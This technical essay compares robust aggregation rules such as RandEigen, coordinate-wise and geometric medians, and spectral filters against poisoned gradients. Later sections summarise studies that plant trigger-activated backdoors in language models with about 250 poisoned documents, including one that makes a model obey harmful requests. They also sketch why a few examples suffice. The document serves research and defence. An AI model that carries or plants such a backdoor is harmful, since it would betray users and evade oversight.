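RandEigen's running time is of order nd log d. Lee and colleagues describe it as the first strong rule with nearly linear running time, although Dong and colleagues had published one six years earlier. For 100 gradients, shortening them takes more computation than any other step. It requires ndk multiplications, about 40 times as many as computing the exact inner-product matrix.

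#### The error bound

The analysis assumes that ε is below 1/12, or about 8%, and that leaving out a small share of the clean gradients never moves their average far. The expected error is then at most β times the clean gradients' standard deviation in their most variable direction, where

β = √20 × (2/ε + 2).

This bound does not contain d, but it grows as ε shrinks, from 116 at ε = 1/12 to 903 at ε = 0.01. The best possible error at ε = 0.01 is of order √ε, which is 0.1. On standard normal data with the same ε, the geometric median's worst-case error stays below 903 until d reaches about 8 billion. RandEigen may do much better than its bound in practice, but the proof alone is not a strong reason to use it on a model with a billion parameters.

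Step 5 also removes many clean gradients when there is no attack. If 100 clean gradients have roughly normal positions along the chosen direction, the furthest is about 2.75 standard deviations out and the average distance is 0.8. The average removal probability is therefore about 0.3, so one round discards about 30 of the 100. Step 4 then stops the process at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.2 its minimum is zero, so it protects no clean gradients.

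#### The evaluation

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen on image-recognition networks with about 2^18 (262,000) parameters, using 100 workers and corrupted fractions of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their largest model was BERT, a 2018 language model with about 2^27 (134 million) parameters. They fine-tuned it to judge whether a text is positive or negative, using 20 workers and corrupted fractions of 5%, 10% and 20%. In both experiments, the 10% and 20% fractions exceed the 1/12 (about 8.3%) that the theory allows.

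RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering at d = 1,000 and over 300 times as fast above d = 8,000. On the image networks, it took 2 to 3 seconds per aggregation, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the two blockwise filters and less than 0.01 seconds for the plain average. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, with BERT falling from 94.5% to 92.5% and the image networks showing no measurable loss.

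With 20% of the workers corrupted, RandEigen kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 92% against every attack tested, including one that reduced the older, blockwise filters to about 10%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the absence of blocks and the new stopping rule. The attack that defeated the older filters relied on their fixed thresholds, so the result doesn't show how RandEigen would perform against an attack designed for it.

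The timings for BERT are hard to interpret. Twenty gradients of 2^27 numbers contain about 100 times as much data as 100 gradients of 2^18, but RandEigen took only 1.6 seconds, less than for the image networks. Perhaps fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model. Either way, these timings are weak evidence of how long RandEigen would take on 134 million parameters, and that is only an eighth of 2^30.

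### Reducing the dimension as a defence

A random projection such as RandEigen's roughly preserves the length of each vector, but not the largest directional variance. It compresses the spread of the clean data from d directions into k, so the variance in each remaining direction rises by a factor of about d/k.

In a million dimensions, k is 1,382 and the clean variance rises from 1 to about 724. The half-normal points still stand out, because their average is about 798 units from the true mean and the clean standard deviation is 27. But added points only 27 units out in a single direction blend in with the clean ones, whereas at full length anything much more than 3 units out would be visible. The error can therefore be of order ε√(d/k), which is 0.27 here and about 7 for 2^30 parameters. This is far less than the geometric median's 331, but it grows with d, and the dimension-free bound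 for RandEigen does not appear to account for it. With fewer than about k gradients, sampling noise hides the effect.

Some defences project the gradients onto a few directions in which honest updates usually vary. With k such directions of equal spread, a median taken among them has a worst-case error of about ε√k instead of ε√d. However, the projection does not weaken an attack that stays within those directions. Tripathi and colleagues combine such a projection with a distance-based rule. Across seven families of attacks, they found that spectral defences helped against bad updates that added variance outside the honest subspace, but gave no advantage against those inside it.

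### Language models and adapters

Fine-tuning a language model often changes far fewer parameters than the model contains. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A model with 128 such adapters has 8.4 million trainable parameters. One update takes 34 megabytes and a hundred take 3.4 gigabytes, so even an ordinary computer can easily compute the inner-product matrix.

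Recent work uses this smaller format, but not necessarily with spectral filtering. *Thermo-FL* (2026) fine-tunes language models on small devices, each of which sends a sparse adapter update. Its server discards updates of unusual length, checks the directions of the rest, clips each coordinate and averages what remains. As described earlier, a length check can miss harmful updates because their lengths can be ordinary. The direction check could catch some of these, depending on how similar their directions are to one another.

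*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) also freezes the original model and trains adapters, along with small modules that process the input. Its method passes messages between agents, some of which may be hostile, over a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two agents. In decentralised training generally, each participant has to aggregate what its neighbours send because there is no central server. With 20 neighbours, it would have to store 86 gigabytes of full gradients for 2^30 parameters, but only about 0.7 gigabytes of adapter updates in the example above.

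Adapters complicate the error bounds because the change to the model is the product BA, and the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. If a server aggregates the entries of B and A separately, a small error in these entries can produce a larger error in the weights, because an error in one matrix is multiplied by the other.

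## Are larger models easier to poison in practice?

The worst-case error of both medians provably grows with the square root of the gradients' total variance, but this does not imply that poisoned models behave worse as they get larger. Extra parameters may add little variance, attackers may not find the worst direction, and a given gradient error may do less harm in a larger network. Larger models also usually train on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it. Experiments are needed to determine how these effects combine.

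### Networks trained with a median

In 2018, Yin and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network with the coordinate-wise median while some machines sent misleading values of moderate size, and reported that the median defended against them. Attacks have improved since. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison in which 20% of the participants were hostile and knew both the aggregation rule and every honest update. The table shows the share of test examples that models trained with the coordinate-wise median got wrong. The paper lists the layers of most networks but not the parameter counts, so these are calculated here from the layers or, for ResNet-18, taken from its standard design.

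| Data and model | Parameters, roughly | No attack | Gaussian attack | Min-Max attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sensor readings, logistic regression | 3,400 | 7% | 9% | 17% | 16% |
| Handwritten digits, small image network | 140,000 to 260,000 | 5% | 16% | 19% | 23% |
| Clothing, same network | 140,000 to 260,000 | 23% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Shopping records, one hidden layer | 718,000 | 23% | 25% | 49% | 48% |
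| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 | 11 million | 25% | 25% | 27% | 84% |

In the Gaussian attack, hostile participants send random vectors. In the Min-Max attack, they send an update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Trim attack is designed to move the result of the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean as far as possible.

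On the photographs, the median withstands every attack in the table except Trim, which raises its error to 84%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give. The Gaussian attack has no measurable effect on the median, although it raises the error of a plain average from 22% to 72%. This fits the earlier calculation that outliers in unrelated directions mostly cancel.

The damage from the most harmful attack grows from 10 percentage points for the smallest model to 59 for the largest. But the rows also differ in data, batch size and learning rate, and some differ in the number of participants. The digits and clothing experiments use the same network, yet the damage is 18 points for digits and 12 for clothing.

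Fang and colleagues also tested a second network on the digits, with one convolutional layer instead of two and no pooling to shrink the image between layers. Leaving out pooling gives it 2.0 to 2.4 million parameters, 9 to 14 times as many as the first network. If every parameter's gradient varied equally, the median's worst-case error would be three to four times as large. But the Trim attack raised the test error from 9% to 25%, slightly less damage than in the smaller network. The larger network also did better against the Min-Max attack and worse against flipped labels. This is the closest the study comes to testing model size, but the two networks also differ in design.

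No experiments seem to have varied only the size of a neural network under median aggregation. In Hoang's experiments, which did vary model size, the largest models did very poorly, but those models were linear in their trained parameters.

Under the Trim attack, the 11-million-parameter network's error on photographs fell from 84% to 24% when the server added copies of one participant's update before taking the median. The network's size therefore did not make the 84% error inevitable either, although the Trim attack was not designed to defeat this defence.

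Tripathi and colleagues tested both medians on the same photographs with a network of only about 10,000 parameters. Two of the ten participants in each round were hostile, and the honest ones held very different mixtures of images. Accuracy averaged over the whole of training was as follows:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Min-max attack | Attack steered in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 45.4% | 35.7% |
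| Geometric median | 57.8% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DnC-PMF, a spectral defence | 51.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% |

Under the steered attack, the geometric median loses 18 points and the spectral defence loses less than 1, as the theory suggests. The network is about a thousandth the size of ResNet-18, so a well-aimed attack can hurt a median even in a small model.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

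The largest experiments on poisoning and model size concern language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports these experiments, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tried to plant a **backdoor**, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

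Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

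They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. The 600-million-parameter model with double data saw about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half saw about 20 billion. These two models differed threefold in size but saw similar amounts of data, and the attack was about equally effective on both.

Whether larger models are easier to poison therefore depends on whether we count the poisoned documents or measure their share of the training data. The number needed stayed the same, while the share fell by a factor of about 22. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier with scale, because a larger collection offers more places to insert the same few documents. They also cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, which found larger models more susceptible.

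The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

The training described did not use robust aggregation, so the results do not test either median. If data grow in proportion to d and the number of poisoned documents is fixed, ε falls like 1/d, so ε√d falls like 1/√d. If we treat each token as a separate point with equal spread in all directions, ε√d is about 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.18 for the largest. The medians' error formula would therefore predict that the largest model is the safest, but the trigger worked equally well in all the models.

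### Why distance from a mean does not measure a hidden trigger

A linear model shows how a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean data there is. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and its weight v starts at 0. The rest of the model already predicts correctly. The attacker wants to raise v to some value v* and labels the poisoned examples accordingly.

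Clean examples have a gradient of 0 in this coordinate, so they never push v in either direction. A poisoned example has gradient v − v*. With ordinary averaging and step size η, each step therefore closes a share ηε of the remaining gap. After T steps the gap has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηε)^T ≈ e^(−ηεT) = e^(−ηN/B),

where B is the batch size and N = εTB is the number of poisoned examples seen so far. The amount of clean data has dropped out.

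This is only a sketch of what happens in a language model, where learning rates and batch sizes change with model size and a trigger has no weight of its own. The sketch also implies that later clean training would never remove the trigger, but in a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

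The attack in the sketch changes one weight by v* without changing any prediction on clean data. If v* is 5, a guarantee that the parameters are within 10 units of the correct ones would not rule out the attack.

Taking the coordinate-wise median of the examples' gradients would block this attack, because most gradients are exactly 0 in the trigger's coordinate. It would also stop the model from learning any genuine feature that appears in fewer than half of the examples. The geometric median does not give this protection, as Lai and colleagues showed with an attack along an axis where the clean data had no spread.

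The coordinate-wise median has a mixed record in real networks, which spread a trigger over many parameters that clean data also use. Fang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack in which hostile participants train on images with a trigger and then enlarge their updates. The trigger worked on 2% of the targeted images for the digits and 96% for the photographs. The overall error on the photographs rose only from 25% to 28%, so someone checking only that figure would hardly have noticed the attack.

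### Loss of quality on clean text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of triggers. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, again without describing any robust aggregation. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

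Δ = C × ε^a.

Across four model sizes, both C and the exponent a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at every ε, but because ε is below 1, a larger exponent means less damage, especially when ε is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger model has twice the C of a smaller one and an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1. The larger model then has less damage when ε is below 1/32, or about 3%, and more damage above that. The fitted trends alone therefore do not show that larger models are more fragile. Both C and the exponent also drifted during training.

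Surprisingly, the exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction around the best clean model, a small ε moves the parameters in proportion to ε and raises the clean loss in proportion to ε². To look for an explanation, they study data with rare, extreme examples, using a form of linear regression that clips those examples at a level chosen to suit ε.

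If the probability of a value above t falls like t^(−q), the excess loss in this regression is of order ε^(2 − 2/q) when data are plentiful, and ε^(q/(q + 2)) when the number of examples only grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For q = 4 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.001 and 0.046, ignoring constants. They differ because each example in this model informs only one parameter, so one poisoned example can dominate a parameter's estimate when there are few examples per parameter. The damage in this model depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, so increasing both in proportion leaves it unchanged. It is still a hypothesis that language models behave the same way.

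### Is a bound that grows with √d informative?

Lee and colleagues note that modern networks typically have more than 2^30 parameters, for which √d is about 33,000, and call bounds of this size "vacuously large". For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, added points can cause an error of order ε√d when gradients vary equally in all directions, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor of √d.

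Lee and colleagues cite an attack as evidence of real harm, but that attack defeated blockwise spectral filters. Their main comparisons include neither the coordinate-wise nor the geometric median, and they report no measurement of a median failing at a billion parameters.

The opposing view is that the bound describes a worst case that real gradients and attackers may not approach. The small networks support this view, since their low effective rank reduces the loss of accuracy from a factor of √d to a single-digit factor. Lee and colleagues themselves also observe that in many known poisoning attacks, corrupted gradients are much longer than clean ones, and a median limits the influence of such gradients well.

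The spread of honest updates also depends on the trainer's choices. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), larger batches reduced this spread, which helped several aggregation rules resist an attack on CIFAR-10. But even when every participant used all its data at every step, only one of the rules tested reached acceptable accuracy.

How relevant the worst case is depends largely on what the attacker can see and control. Hostile participants who know the honest updates can aim their own in the most damaging direction, as the Trim attack did successfully against median aggregation on a model with 11 million parameters. An attacker who plants web pages before training starts may not be able to keep pushing the model in one direction for thousands of steps.

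The federated experiments had too few workers to reveal a loss of √d. For ResNet-18, √d is about 3,300, but with 80 honest updates, the gain from a bound based on the largest directional variance is at most a factor of about 9, by the earlier argument about the number of workers. A real test would need to compare a median over thousands of separate gradients from a large model with spectral filtering under the same attack.

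Even a much better estimator would not stop some attacks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might bias each update only slightly and still achieve a harmful goal over the whole of training, and they exclude such attacks from the scope of their defence. The trigger weight could be attacked this way because the loss on clean data has zero curvature (μ = 0) along it. The earlier bound of b/μ therefore sets no limit on the parameter error there, however small the gradient error b is.
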